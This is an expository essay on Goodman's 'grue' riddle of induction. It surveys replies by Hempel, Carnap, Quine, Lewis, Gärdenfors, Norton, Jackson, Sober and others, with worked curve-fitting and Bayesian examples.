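*Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel* points out that nobody had formally derived a contradiction from Hempel's theory, although people often describe the grue argument as showing that the theory is inconsistent. Hooker, who wrote the paper, doubts that anyone can derive one. Hempel had proved that all the hypotheses a consistent report confirms are consistent with each other. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are consistent, because both would be true if every emerald were green and examined before t. They conflict only if at least one emerald is not examined before t, and a report about examined emeralds does not entail that there is one. Under Hempel's definition, the report even confirms that there are none, since every emerald it mentions was examined before t.

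This saves the definition from contradiction, but the result is hard to accept, because looking at some emeralds today is no reason to think that nobody will find a new one tomorrow. Hooker thinks "grue" creates a serious, though informal, difficulty for every theory of confirmation. Hempel also accepted the point. In a passage Hooker quotes, Hempel calls a thing "blite" if someone examined it before t and it is black, or nobody did and it is white. Black ravens observed before t formally confirm that all ravens are blite, but they lend no real support to the claim that the remaining ravens are white. He concluded that confirmation cannot be "adequately defined by syntactical means alone", that is, by the form of the sentences. His ravens also avoid the quibble that there could not be a blue emerald because jewellers use the word "emerald" only for green stones.

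### Stones that stay green

Goodman's definition doesn't require any emerald to change colour, though many readers think that a grue emerald is green until t and then turns blue. An emerald that a jeweller examined before t and found to be green is grue. After t it will still be green and grue, because a thing examined before t only has to be green. A blue emerald that nobody digs up until after t is also grue, and it was blue all along.

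The relevant time is when someone examines the emerald, not when it formed. The emeralds now underground formed long before midnight tonight, and if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines by then are already blue. Examining a stone does not turn it green, either. If the hypothesis were true, people would just happen to have found the green stones first. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, quotes a comparison with someone who draws all the green marbles from a jar before any of the blue ones.

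The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue*, which collects Goodman's exact wordings from the different editions, gives a good reason for taking the definition literally. Philosophers of science usually imagined a researcher who examines one specimen after another, as Hempel did with his ravens. Nobody imagined the researcher re-examining a specimen to check whether it had changed. In this setting, the most perverse prediction that the emeralds already examined could support is that all the others are a different colour, which is what "All emeralds are grue" predicts.

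Hooker notices another ambiguity. "Not examined before t" could apply to everything that nobody examined before t, including things nobody will ever examine, or only to things that someone examines after t. The wider reading fits Goodman's definition better, because the definition divides everything into things examined before t and "other things". On that reading, the grue hypothesis covers every emerald in the universe, including those no one will ever see.

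"All emeralds are grue" also doesn't mean that emeralds are both green and blue, or some colour in between. Goodman warned against a similar mistake about "grund", which applies to green things examined up to t and to round things not examined by then. All emeralds could be grund without any being both green and round, for example if the examined ones were green and square and the rest were red and round.

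### The version in which colours change

The idea that emeralds change colour comes from a later definition. In 1960 the philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein used "grue" for the colour a thing has at a given time. A thing is grue before t whenever it is green, and afterwards whenever it is blue. An emerald can stay grue past t only by turning from green to blue, and if all emeralds are always grue, they all change at the same time.

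This version is open to an objection that does not apply to Goodman's original hypothesis, under which no emerald changes colour. According to Kowalenko, Israel argued in 2004 that it would be very strange for all emeralds to change colour at the same instant without any cause, so we have good reason not to believe that they will. Barker and Achinstein's arguments were partly about whether an imaginary "Mr. Grue" would see things as grue or as green. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) holds that these arguments are irrelevant to the predicate Goodman defined.

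The two versions also require different information to tell whether a stone is grue. On Barker and Achinstein's, it is enough to see the stone and know today's date. On Goodman's, as the blog post *proving grues temporality* (2008) points out, someone looking at the stone in perfect light still has to find out when anyone first observed it.

Israel thought that philosophers who used the second version had misunderstood the riddle and weakened it. Kowalenko disagrees. He lists about a dozen philosophers who used it, among them Saul Kripke, Ian Hacking and Goodman himself, who adopted it without complaint in his reply to Barker and Achinstein. He also thinks Israel's objection fails even against this version, because people who had "grue" as a simple colour word would see no change at t and would not look for a cause. Goodman later wrote that basically the same riddle arises on either interpretation,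 but that the original does not require anything to change colour to remain grue. Kowalenko seems right that both versions raise the problem. But an answer to the riddle has to work against the original too, so one that relies on the strangeness of a sudden change is at best incomplete.

### The same problem with numbers

The riddle doesn't depend on colours, or on odd words. Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches. One kilogram stretches it 2 centimetres, two kilograms 4 centimetres, and three kilograms 6 centimetres. The natural hypothesis is that the stretch y is twice the weight x:

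y = 2x

The following hypothesis fits the measurements equally well:

y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero at all three measured points, because its first bracket is zero at x = 1, its second at x = 2 and its third at x = 3. At x = 4 the term is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the first hypothesis predicts a stretch of 8 centimetres and the second predicts 14.

If we multiply the extra term by a number c, the curve still goes through all three points, but the prediction for four kilograms becomes 8 + 6c. With c = 2 the prediction is 20 centimetres, and we can get any other prediction by changing c. Choosing c to suit a prediction is like choosing a predicate to suit a prediction about roses. More measurements do not remove the problem, since for each new one we can multiply the extra term by another bracket that is zero at that point.

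Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, observes that people had long known past patterns can continue in different ways. According to Norton, Goodman added the claim that no account of induction can distinguish between the rival continuations, because "green" and "blue" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen" just as easily as the other way round.

The obvious answer to the curve problem is to choose the simplest equation, and the straight line has visibly fewer terms than its rival. This test doesn't distinguish "All emeralds are grue" from "All emeralds are green", because both have the form "All F are G" and neither is longer or more complicated. The curve can also be made to look simple by changing the variable. If someone records z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) instead of y, the curve's equation becomes z = 2x, which looks as simple as the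 straight line's equation did.

### Hume's regularities and Popper's refutations

"Grue" also shows why Goodman faulted Hume for not saying which regularities form habits. Every emerald found to be green so far has also been grue, so the two regularities have had the same number of instances. Yet people come to expect green emeralds and not grue ones, so repetition alone cannot explain which habits they form. Goodman remarks that "regularities are where you find them" and that they can be found anywhere. If Hume calls a prediction valid when it continues a past regularity, he excludes nothing, because every prediction continues some past regularity.

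Hume says that people expect similar effects from causes that look similar. One could defend him by saying that green things resemble each other and grue things do not, but his theory would then depend on a list of the similarities that matter, which he did not provide. All grue things are alike in being grue, and the defense would need to explain why this similarity does not count.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could do without induction. In his view, scientists guess at hypotheses and then try to refute them. Evidence never makes a hypothesis probable, but one that has survived severe tests is "corroborated", and scientists may prefer it to those that have failed. But "All emeralds are grue" has survived every test that "All emeralds are green" has survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account of corroboration needs the distinction between lawlike and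 accidental statements as much as an account of induction does. *Goodman's Paradox* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, argues more generally that the riddle affects any theory that relates hypotheses to observed instances, whether favourable or unfavourable.

A follower of Popper could answer that the two hypotheses will soon make different predictions. If someone examines a new emerald tomorrow and finds it green, the grue hypothesis is refuted. But there is a similar hypothesis in which t is a day later, and another for every date after that. On any given day, infinitely many of them have passed all the same tests as the green hypothesis. People who have to act today still need a reason to prefer one of the unrefuted hypotheses.

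Another Popperian reply is that nobody has seriously proposed the grue hypothesis to solve a scientific problem, and scientists do not have to consider every hypothesis that someone could make up. This fairly describes what scientists do, but it also means that they somehow decide which hypotheses to take seriously before any test can distinguish between them, and Goodman wanted to know how.

### What the argument proves

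In his foreword to the 1983 edition of Goodman's book, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam took the argument to prove that inductive logic is not formal in the way deductive logic is, because the form of an inference does not determine whether it is a good induction. "All emeralds examined so far are green, so the next one will be green" has the same form as the sentence with "grue" in place of "green", but only the first is a good inference.

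If a rule lets us extend every predicate from examined to unexamined cases, we should expect the next emerald to be both green and blue, so the rule is useless even to someone with no opinion about emeralds. But to call one inference good and the other bad, we must also judge that "green" is the right predicate to extend. Goodman takes this judgment from accepted practice and does not argue for it. This makes the riddle an example of his own method, since a simple rule has to change because it leads to an inference nobody is willing to accept.

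For this reason the argument does not show that induction is unjustified. Hume's argument challenges the prediction that the next emerald will be green, whereas Goodman assumes that this prediction is good and shows that one attempt to state the rule behind it fails. Similarly, someone can speak English well without being able to state its grammar, and the failure of one proposed grammar is no reason to doubt that there are correct English sentences. A sceptic who thinks both predictions about emeralds are equally unfounded can accept Goodman's reasoning but needs another argument for scepticism.

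### Whether the preference has to be innate

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a conclusion about psychology from the riddle. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that learning from experience means testing hypotheses against evidence. Since any evidence fits many hypotheses, a learner must prefer some of them before the evidence comes in, and Fodor took these preferences to be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued similarly about language. Children hear a limited number of sentences that fit many grammars, but they all arrive at much the same one, so he concluded that they are born with restrictions on which grammars to consider.

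The riddle makes the first step of this argument look strong. Suppose a child tried to learn from experience that "green" is a better predicate to extend than "grue". Every correct prediction she has made with "green" would also have been correct with "grue", provided t is still in the future. She cannot learn from her past successes which one to use, so she must already have some preference.

Putnam did not think it follows that the preference is innate. At most, the argument shows that anyone making an induction must have some ordering of hypotheses at that time, not that people are born with the ordering or keep the same one throughout their lives. A child may get it from the language and habits of the people around her, and it may change as their practices change. Nobody extended "conducts electricity" from one piece of copper to another before there was a theory of electricity. Goodman's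 own solution also makes the ordering a product of history, since it appeals to how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. He opposed innate ideas, and criticised Chomsky's version of them in a dialogue published in 1967.

Fodor could still ask how the child learns the language. Her parents call a few things "green" and she goes on to use the word for new things, which is itself a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. She could have taken them to mean "grue". It seems hard to deny that infants have some unlearned tendency to treat certain things as alike. But such a tendency is much less than an innate ordering of all the hypotheses a person could consider, and later learning could correct it. It would also leave Goodman's question open. An inborn preference for "green" would explain why people expect the next emerald to be green, but creatures born with a preference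 for "grue" would have made equally successful predictions up to now, and their preference would be just as innate.

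## Answers that rule out predicates like grue

Many people who first encounter Goodman's emerald example think the problem is the word "grue". Its definition mentions a time, and "green" seems to need no such definition, so perhaps rules of induction should exclude words like "grue".

In 1947, soon after Goodman's article about the marbles, Carnap proposed that only purely qualitative predicates are projectible. He called a predicate purely qualitative if its meaning can be given without referring to any particular time, place or thing, and positional if it cannot. "Green" and "hard" are purely qualitative, while "drawn by VE Day" is positional. The idea has some appeal, since we don't expect a basic law of physics to mention a particular city or date. It also rules out projecting the generalization that all men now in this room are third sons, because "man now in this room" refers to a place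 and a time.

But the test can't depend only on how a hypothesis is worded. Goodman points out that "All grass is green" is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green", so a rule against hypotheses with an equivalent that mentions a place would exclude every hypothesis. Carnap therefore has to pick out the predicates whose meaning really involves a time or a place. Goodman replies that which predicates these are depends on which words a language starts with. English speakers start with "green" and "blue" and use them to define "grue" and "bleen". A grue thing is green if someone examines it before t and otherwise blue, and for a bleen thing the colours are reversed.

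Now imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and have to learn our words from a dictionary. Their dictionary would read:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or nobody does and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or nobody does and it is grue.

These definitions are correct. For example, a green stone that nobody examines before t is bleen by the English definitions, and an unexamined bleen thing is green by the other dictionary, so the two agree. The other cases work out the same way. For people who use this dictionary, "grue" is the basic word and the definition of "green" mentions a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a predicate is positional is relative to a language, and the two languages match in all their grammatical and semantic properties.

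We cannot rule out "grue" by pointing out that green things examined before and after t are the same colour, whereas grue things are not. Grue-speakers can have their own word for sameness, which applies to two things if both are grue or both are bleen. By that standard, a green stone examined today and a green stone first examined after t are different. Norton generalises the point, arguing that as long as the two sets of definitions mirror each other, any formal virtue that someone finds in "green" has a counterpart in "grue".

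### Whether a grue-speaker needs a calendar

In 1960 Barker and Achinstein tried to find a difference in how people use "green" and "grue". They imagined a Mr. Grue, who has "grue" as a basic colour word. We can see that a leaf is green without knowing the date, but it seems that Mr. Grue has to see the leaf and know the date to call it grue. They also argued that one green patch on a colour card shows how green things look at any date, but a card for "grue" would need a green patch for the time before t and a blue one for afterwards.

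Goodman replied in the same year that Mr. Grue could make the same argument against us. A patch stands for a colour only because people have some understanding of what matches it. We let a patch stand for whatever matches it in being green, but Mr. Grue can let the same patch stand for whatever matches it in being grue. From his point of view, we are the ones who need two patches, a grue one up to t and a bleen one later.

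Still, if Mr. Grue has eyes like ours, then unlike us he needs to know the date to choose between his color words. If he woke from a long illness with no idea of the date and saw a leaf, he would not know which word to use. This is a good reason to think that no ordinary human being is a Mr. Grue. But Putnam argued that this fact about human eyes does not settle much about predicates.

He did this with an imaginary instrument, a sealed box with a colour sensor, a clock and a lamp. The lamp lights if the clock shows a time before t and the stone is green, or a later time and the stone is blue. Someone who uses the box on stones fresh from the mine can tell which are grue without knowing the date. An animal with such a box as a sense organ would sort stones into grue and bleen as easily as we sort them into green and blue. One could object that the box works differently after t. Mr. Grue would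 answer that the box responds to grue stones throughout, and that our eyes change, since they respond to grue stones differently before and after t.

*An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* distinguishes whether Mr. Grue would see things as grue from whether people could have a scheme of sensory words different from ours. Goodman's symmetry requires only that such a language be possible, whatever its speakers would experience.

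### Teaching by pointing

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter condition in the 1960s. He wanted basic inductions to use only predicates whose instances look alike, so that someone can teach them by pointing, without a verbal definition. A teacher can point to grass, limes and emeralds, then to some things that are not green, and the learner will understand "green". Nobody could teach "grue" this way, because a human learner who is shown grue things before t will learn "green" instead.

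Putnam objected first that the box makes "grue" teachable by pointing, since a learner can watch which stones light the lamp. His second objection was that if Salmon rules out instruments, he also excludes legitimate predicates such as "radioactive". No one can see or feel that a lump of ore is radioactive, yet physicists extend the predicate from samples they have tested to ones they have not.

Salmon might let "radioactive" back in by saying that the induction is, strictly speaking, about the clicks of a Geiger counter, since anyone can learn by pointing what a click is. But then the induction about the box is just as good. The lamp has lit for every emerald so far, and "lights the lamp" is an observable predicate that mentions no time. If we extend it to the first emerald mined after t, we predict that the lamp will light, which it will do only if the stone is blue. Extending "looks green"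 predicts a green stone, so two predicates that meet Salmon's condition lead to incompatible predictions. We would trust our eyes over the lamp because we know there is a clock in the box, but Salmon's condition on predicates does not supply that knowledge.

### Similarity and natural kinds

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine suggested that a projectible predicate is one that is true of the members of a kind, and that things of one kind resemble each other. He thus based projectibility on similarity between things rather than on a feature of language. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one that are both grue.

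Quine also applied his idea about kinds to Hempel's ravens. Ravens are a kind and so are black things, but non-ravens and non-black things are not. A yellow cow therefore does not support "Whatever is not black is not a raven", even though that sentence is equivalent to "All ravens are black". Black ravens support both sentences.

Quine could not define a kind in more basic terms. A kind can't be just any set, because any objects form a set, including all the grue things. According to Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, Quine tried to explain kinds by similarity and similarity by kinds, decided that they were "substantially one notion", and found no satisfactory analysis of either.

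In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls our sense of similarity an animal endowment. He presumes that natural selection produced it, so far as it fits the regularities of nature and makes our simple inductions succeed. Animals whose expectations were always wrong would tend to die before they had young. As people mature, their standards of similarity change, and eventually scientific theories set them. Colour helps an animal find ripe fruit, but Quine did not expect colours to count as kinds in a theory of the universe. So "green", like "grue", may not be much of a kind by the standard of mature science. Chemists would rather generalize about the traces of chromium that make emeralds green.

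Evolution explains why people have a sense of similarity that has worked, but it does not distinguish green from grue, since a preference for either would have worked equally well up to now. Quine did not claim otherwise. He used Darwin's theory, which itself rests on induction, to explain why induction works if it does work, and he thought philosophers had no position outside science from which to justify induction. On this view, the answer to how we know that similarity in colour will remain a good guide is that our best science relies on such similarities.

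### Natural properties

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that this difference between green and grue does not depend on people. The opposite of "natural" in this sense is closer to "arbitrary", or to Lewis's own "gerrymandered", which compares an unnatural property to an electoral district with absurd boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* warns that the opposite is not "artificial". In Lewis's view, having unit electric charge is perfectly natural, and being green is much less natural, but more natural than being grue.

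In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis brings in "grue" to answer a question about minds. Suppose Ann has seen many green emeralds and behaves as if she expects more. What makes it true that she believes emeralds are green, and not that they are grue? We might say that an interpretation of Ann has to make sense of what she does, given what she has seen. Lewis shows that this is not enough:

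1. An interpretation assigns Ann a probability for each way the world could be, and a value for how good or bad she would find it.
2. Some of these possible worlds differ only in matters Ann never observes. Her evidence and her behaviour are the same in all of them.
3. Take two such worlds, one ordinary and one in which everything Ann does not observe is wildly unlike what she does. Swap the probabilities and values that the interpretation gives them.
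4. The total probability of the group stays the same, and so does its expected value. Every action that made sense before the swap still makes sense.

With enough swaps, we can credit Ann with bizarre expectations about everything out of her sight, and nothing she does will count against this interpretation. Lewis concludes that interpretation needs a further principle, which he calls charity. We should credit people with beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. He thinks that being reasonable includes a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue, because green is the more natural property.

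Lewis treats a puzzle of Kripke's similarly. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if either number is above some limit. A schoolchild who has only added small numbers has done nothing that fits addition better than quaddition. Lewis holds that she still means addition, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and addition is therefore the default. A person can mean quaddition, but only by a special effort, such as deciding to adopt it to tease philosophers.

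Lewis holds that being natural is part of what qualifies a property to be the content of a thought, unless something points the other way. He denies that this is a discovery about which properties people happen to prefer.

If this is right, it explains why people count as thinking about green without having done anything to exclude grue. It does less to justify predicting that emeralds will be green. A philosopher who has read Goodman can sincerely expect the next emerald after t to be grue. Lewis would call her expectation unreasonable, but the principle of charity relies on a prior view of which expectations are reasonable and provides no argument for it. It is also unclear how we know which properties are natural. Appealing to physics raises the same problem, because physicists arrived at charge, one of Lewis's examples, by induction from observations that would equally fit a theory with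 a grue-like counterpart in its place.

Scholz thinks that natural properties can still help with justification. If the structure of the world soundly explains why some predicates are projectible, we have more reason to trust those predicates. That seems true, but someone who doubts whether "green" matches the structure of the world will also doubt the explanation.

### Colours as regions of a space

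In 1990 the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that the mind represents qualities as positions in a space, where things that seem alike lie close together. Colours have three dimensions, hue, saturation and brightness, and hue runs in a circle. He defined a property as a region of the space and a natural property as a convex region, which contains everything lying between any two of its points.

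Gärdenfors rejects "grue" because the region it covers is not convex, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose red is at 0 degrees on the circle, green at 120, blue-green at 180 and blue at 240, and that "green" covers 90 to 150 degrees and "blue" covers 210 to 270. "Grue" also depends on when someone first examines a thing, so we add a dimension for that time by stacking copies of the circle, one for each moment, into a cylinder. "Green" then covers a straight column up the side of the cylinder, which is convex. The region for "grue" jumps from the green column to the blue column at t. Suppose a green stone at 120 degrees is first examined a day before t, and a blue stone at 240 degrees a day after t. Both are grue, but the point halfway between them is at 180 degrees and time t, where a stone would be blue-green and therefore not grue.

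Mr. Grue can redraw the cylinder. He leaves everything before t as it is and turns over each circle from t onwards, replacing each angle by 360 degrees minus that angle. Red and blue-green stay where they were, green moves from 120 to 240 degrees, and blue moves from 240 to 120. In his drawing, "grue" is a straight column and "green" is broken. Turning a circle over doesn't change the distance between any two colours on it, so the two drawings give the same similarity between any two stones on the same side of t. They differ only for pairs with one stone examined before t and one first examined later, and nobody can compare such a pair until t.

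Mormann (1993) connects the problem of natural predicates with an old dispute over whether the geometry of a space is a fact or a convention. The redrawn cylinder shows why the two are related. Mormann also argues against Gärdenfors that in many cases convexity does not separate natural predicates from unnatural ones.

Gärdenfors can answer that the space has to fit data on people's judgments. Psychologists ask people how similar various colour patches look, then place the patches so that the distances match the answers as closely as possible. People don't judge that a blue stone found after t would be more like today's emeralds than a green one would, so the space that describes their judgments is ours and not Mr. Grue's. The criterion therefore tells us something about which predicates people will extend, though not everything, because Gärdenfors regards convexity as necessary but not sufficient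 for a natural property. Scholz gives the example of being non-black, which is convex but hardly natural.

The answer does not explain why anyone should rely on human judgments of similarity. Scholz argues that Gärdenfors can only appeal to the success of these judgments in practice, as Hume and Goodman already did. Such success does not favour "green" over "grue". In 2024 Scholz concluded that we need a stronger notion of natural kinds, on which they exist independently of minds.

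Scholz's more recent work is more cautious about this. His dissertation *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (2025), which includes a paper written with Gottfried Vosgerau, separates two things that had been run together under the word "natural". The first is cognitive sparseness. Compact concepts let minds with limited memory carry a lot of information, and convexity may well be a sign of this sparseness. The second is objectivity, for which Scholz now recommends looking at scientific practice. He describes his thinking as having moved from realism to pragmatism. The later position gives a more usable answer to how we find out which properties are natural, but it also brings him nearer to Goodman, who started from accepted practice and offered no further test of it.

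### Whether the symmetry defeats itself

Norton thinks the symmetry between green and grue is the only new thing in the riddle. He accepts the symmetry and argues that it does no harm. If it is complete, the two descriptions probably state the same facts, and a theory of induction should not choose between them. If it is incomplete, the theory can use whatever breaks it to choose between them.

The first half of this relies on a way of reasoning from physics. In Newton's theory, the gravitational field assigns a number, the potential, to each point in space. Adding the same amount to the potential everywhere gives a mathematically different description, but objects move exactly as before because only differences in potential affect them. Physicists conclude that both descriptions are of the same field. Norton allows that two matching descriptions can sometimes be about different things, but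 only if something outside the descriptions makes those things different. For instance, two parallel planes have identical geometries but different positions in the surrounding space.

To show what complete symmetry would look like, Norton imagines that every emerald is carved as a right hand, a left hand or a sphere. An emerald is "reft-handed" if someone examines it before t and it is right-handed, or nobody does and it is left-handed. All the emeralds examined so far are right-handed, and so they are also reft-handed. In our world "All emeralds are right-handed" and "All emeralds are reft-handed" are different hypotheses, since we could carry a glove from one emerald to another and see whether it fits both. Norton then puts each emerald in a separate space, with no way of getting from one to another and no larger space that contains them all. Inside each space it is arbitrary which hand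 we call the right one, and there is no fact about whether emeralds in different spaces have the same handedness. Both hypotheses now mean only that no emerald is a sphere, so it is no fault in a theory of induction if it supports them equally.

A defender of Goodman can object that we do not need such a strange world. Whenever Norton names a fact that breaks the symmetry, we can replace it with its grue-like counterpart, and continue until we have rewritten all of science. Norton answers that the two versions of science would then differ, if at all, only in a way that nobody could ever express.

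He illustrates this with a world in which all lengths and durations double at t and all masses halve. The speed of light keeps its value, as does Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Light that was green, at 550 trillion cycles a second, drops to 275 trillion, which is infrared, so emeralds are green before t and infrared afterwards. But clocks now run at half speed, and every prism and colour chart has changed to match, so no measurement reveals the difference. (Norton has to assume that there is no gravity, because the gravitational constant would become four times as large and reveal the change.) He thinks the sensible conclusion is that only the units have changed. He answers the objection that emeralds cannot be both green and grue by saying that the two claims belong to different total descriptions, just as an object can have size 1 in inches and size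 2.54 in centimetres.

In ordinary life, the symmetry between green and grue fails. Norton's example is that gems of one type generally share physical properties, including colour, while grue-like properties show no such constancy. He holds that local facts like this, not universal rules, license inductions.

A follower of Goodman can reasonably reply that the fact about gems is meant to cover gems nobody has examined, and that everything seen so far fits equally well with the claim that gems of one type share their grue-like colours. Norton acknowledges that we will ask how we know the fact about gems, and he refers the question to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. But grue-like predicates can be used there too. Using them is harmless, like a change of units, only if they replace ordinary predicates throughout science, and the troublesome hypotheses replace far fewer. If all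 gems first examined after t were a different colour from the earlier ones, while grass, prisms and eyes stayed as they are, anyone could see the difference. What we know about grass and prisms counts against this hypothesis only if we are right to extend that knowledge past t and apply it to gems.

Norton would call this the old problem, and he does not try to solve it in his paper. His argument does seem to establish that the symmetry alone cannot prove that every theory of induction must fail, but it is less clear that Goodman thought it could. Goodman took the symmetry to defeat theories based only on the form or meaning of words. His own theory uses how often people have projected a predicate. People have projected "green" for centuries and "grue" hardly ever, and no redefinition changes that record. So Goodman also relies on a fact that breaks the symmetry, but it is a fact about people's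 past predictions, while Norton wanted one about gems.

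## Answers from evidence and probability

Some philosophers trace the problem to how people use the evidence rather than to a fault in the word "grue". Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that every consistent predicate is projectible, including "grue". In his view, anyone who projected "grue" from the examined emeralds would be ignoring our knowledge that those emeralds would not have been grue if nobody had examined them.

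### If nobody had looked

Jackson starts with the rule that if all the examined Fs have been G, we may infer that the other Fs are G too. He adds that we may not use this rule when we know that the examined Fs would not have been G if nobody had examined them. The same restriction applies to other features that set the sample apart. Every lobster a diner has seen may have been red, but she knows that those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them, so she can't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red.

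If a jeweller had left one of his green emeralds in the ground, it would still have been green. But it would not have been grue, because an unexamined thing is grue only if it is blue. So Jackson's condition blocks the inference to "All emeralds are grue" and allows that to "All emeralds are green".

We can test this on a case where looking at a thing does change it. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about photography finds a box of photographic paper. She takes out one sheet at a time and studies it on a sunny windowsill, and every sheet she studies is dark, because daylight darkens the paper. The sheets still in the box are white. Let "dight" apply to things that are dark if someone has examined them and white if nobody has. Her sheets are all dight as well as dark. Once she learns what light does to the paper, she knows that if she had left them in the box, they would have been white,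 and so still dight. Under Jackson's condition, she should therefore project "dight", and she correctly predicts that the remaining sheets are white. A ban on words like "grue" would have led her to predict that they are dark.

In 2003 the philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith connected this with ordinary scientific method. Researchers who generalise from a sample have to check that collecting it did not affect the property they are studying. The link between being observed and being dark is physical in the case of the paper. The definition of "grue" creates a similar link, which spoils the sample in the same way. Godfrey-Smith also thinks that the truth of the counterfactuals matters, whereas Jackson's condition concerns what we know. Before the woman learns about light, Jackson's condition permits her to infer that all the sheets are dark, but Godfrey-Smith's does not, even though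 she cannot tell that anything is wrong.

### Emeroses, swans and lists

Goodman's emeroses are emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. Those examined so far would have been green even if nobody had examined them, so Jackson's condition does not stop us from concluding that all emeroses are green, including the roses first examined after t. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added that the examined Fs must also be things that would still have been Fs if nobody had examined them. This added condition blocks the inference, because an emerald that nobody examines is not an emerose.

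Godfrey-Smith showed that a bad induction can meet the new condition. If "emerose" applies to all emeralds and to unexamined roses, the examined emeralds would have been emeroses even if no one had examined them. His later account therefore rules out an induction if the examined Fs are G because of some feature that other Fs lack. Emeralds are green because of their chemistry, which roses don't share.

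This condition seems to exclude too much. Before a Dutch expedition found black swans in Western Australia in 1697, Europeans had seen only white swans and inferred that all swans were white. The European birds are white because of genes that the black Australian ones lack, so the condition makes the inference defective from the start. The same would be true of almost any induction with a false conclusion, since the examined cases usually differ from the exceptions for some reason. Goodman wanted a well-supported prediction to count as good even if it turned out false.

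A predicate defined by a list raises a different problem. In 2005 Robert Schwartz revived an example from the American philosopher Israel Scheffler. Suppose people have examined 999 emeralds and given each one a name. The predicate applies to any of those 999 if it is green and to anything else if it is blue. An emerald on the list would have satisfied the predicate even if nobody had examined it, because it would still have been the same emerald. Goodman's numbered marbles of 1946 worked the same way.

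One could answer that we know these emeralds satisfy the predicate only because we know they are on the list, and nobody would project "is on the list" to an emerald that is not on it. That seems right about our own reasoning. But the answer depends on how we came to apply the predicate, and someone who had it as a basic word might have applied it without checking a list.

### Counterfactuals for a grue-speaker

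A grue-speaker can reverse Jackson's argument by saying that if nobody had examined the emerald, it would still have been grue, and so would not have been green. If we may use our counterfactuals to defend our predictions, perhaps he may do the same. Adina Roskies raised this objection in 2008 and Christopher Dorst in 2016.

Warren (2021) replies in *Gruesome Counterfactuals* that the symmetry between the two languages does not extend this far. Everyone agrees that Goodman's definition of "green" in terms of "grue" is correct. But whether an emerald would have been blue if the jeweller had left it in the ground depends on what emeralds are like. Someone who thinks it would have been blue believes that examining stones is connected with their colour, as it is with photographic paper. What we know of minerals and light counts against that belief.

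Dorst's version is harder to answer. On the usual theory, a counterfactual is true if, among the possible situations where its first part is true, its second part holds in those most similar to the actual one. A grue-speaker could accept all our physics but judge that a situation where the unexamined stone is blue is more similar to the actual one than a situation where it is green. Warren thinks that somebody who used "similar" this way, and "would" to match, would no longer mean what we mean by those words, and so would not be disagreeing with us.

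Warren accepts that Jackson's account relies on background knowledge that needs a long explanation from a general theory of nature. That theory covers stones nobody has examined, so we must already have generalized from observed cases. Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm, who defend related accounts, require only that a person believe the relevant counterfactuals. On their accounts, a grue-speaker with the opposite beliefs can also be justified, relative to those beliefs. Jackson's condition explains well why people with our beliefs should not project a newly invented predicate, but not why they should have those beliefs.

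### Prior probability and likelihood

Bayesians represent these background beliefs as probabilities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in, and its posterior probability is the one it has afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes's theorem connects them:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ probability of the evidence

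Suppose someone gives "All emeralds are green" a prior of 0.6 and "All emeralds are grue" a prior of 0.001. The evidence is that all the emeralds examined before t are green, and she gives this a probability of 0.7 in advance. Both hypotheses entail it, so both have a likelihood of 1. The posteriors are:

- All emeralds are green: 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.857
- All emeralds are grue: 0.001 ÷ 0.7 = 0.0014

The evidence has raised the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, so the green one is still 600 times as probable as the grue one. It has eliminated only possibilities in which some examined emerald was not green. If she had started with the two priors reversed, she would now think the grue hypothesis 600 times as probable as the green one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

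Sober, in *No Model, No Inference* (1994), draws the conclusion that any difference between the two hypotheses must come from their priors. He also separates what the evidence does for a generalisation from what it does for a prediction. In a simplified version of his example, someone tosses a fair coin a thousand times, putting a green ball in an urn for each head and a red one for each tail. She draws 250 balls, without putting any back, and they are all green. It is now far more probable that all thousand are green, because 250 chances for that to fail have gone. But the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, since the coin tosses were independent. (Sober's own version puts each ball back, which slightly spoils the result, because the same green ball can come up twice.)

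Sober takes this to refute Goodman's claim that only lawlike statements are confirmed by their instances, since it would be an accident if every ball in the urn were green. But Goodman had already denied that evidence confirms a claim merely by settling part of it. The green balls support the claim about the whole urn only by settling what color those balls are. The calculation above shows only the same kind of support from the examined emeralds, so it leaves open what to expect of the next emerald.

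Sober shows that past green emeralds support the prediction that the next one is green only if the probability that the past ones and the next one are all green is greater than the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose the probability that the past emeralds are all green is 0.4, and the probability that the next one is green is 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.12, and seeing the past emeralds changes nothing. If the probability of both is 0.17, seeing that the past emeralds are green raises the probability that the next one is green from 0.3 to 0.17 ÷ 0.4, or 0.425. The evidence has then confirmed the prediction, but the next emerald is still more likely not to be green.

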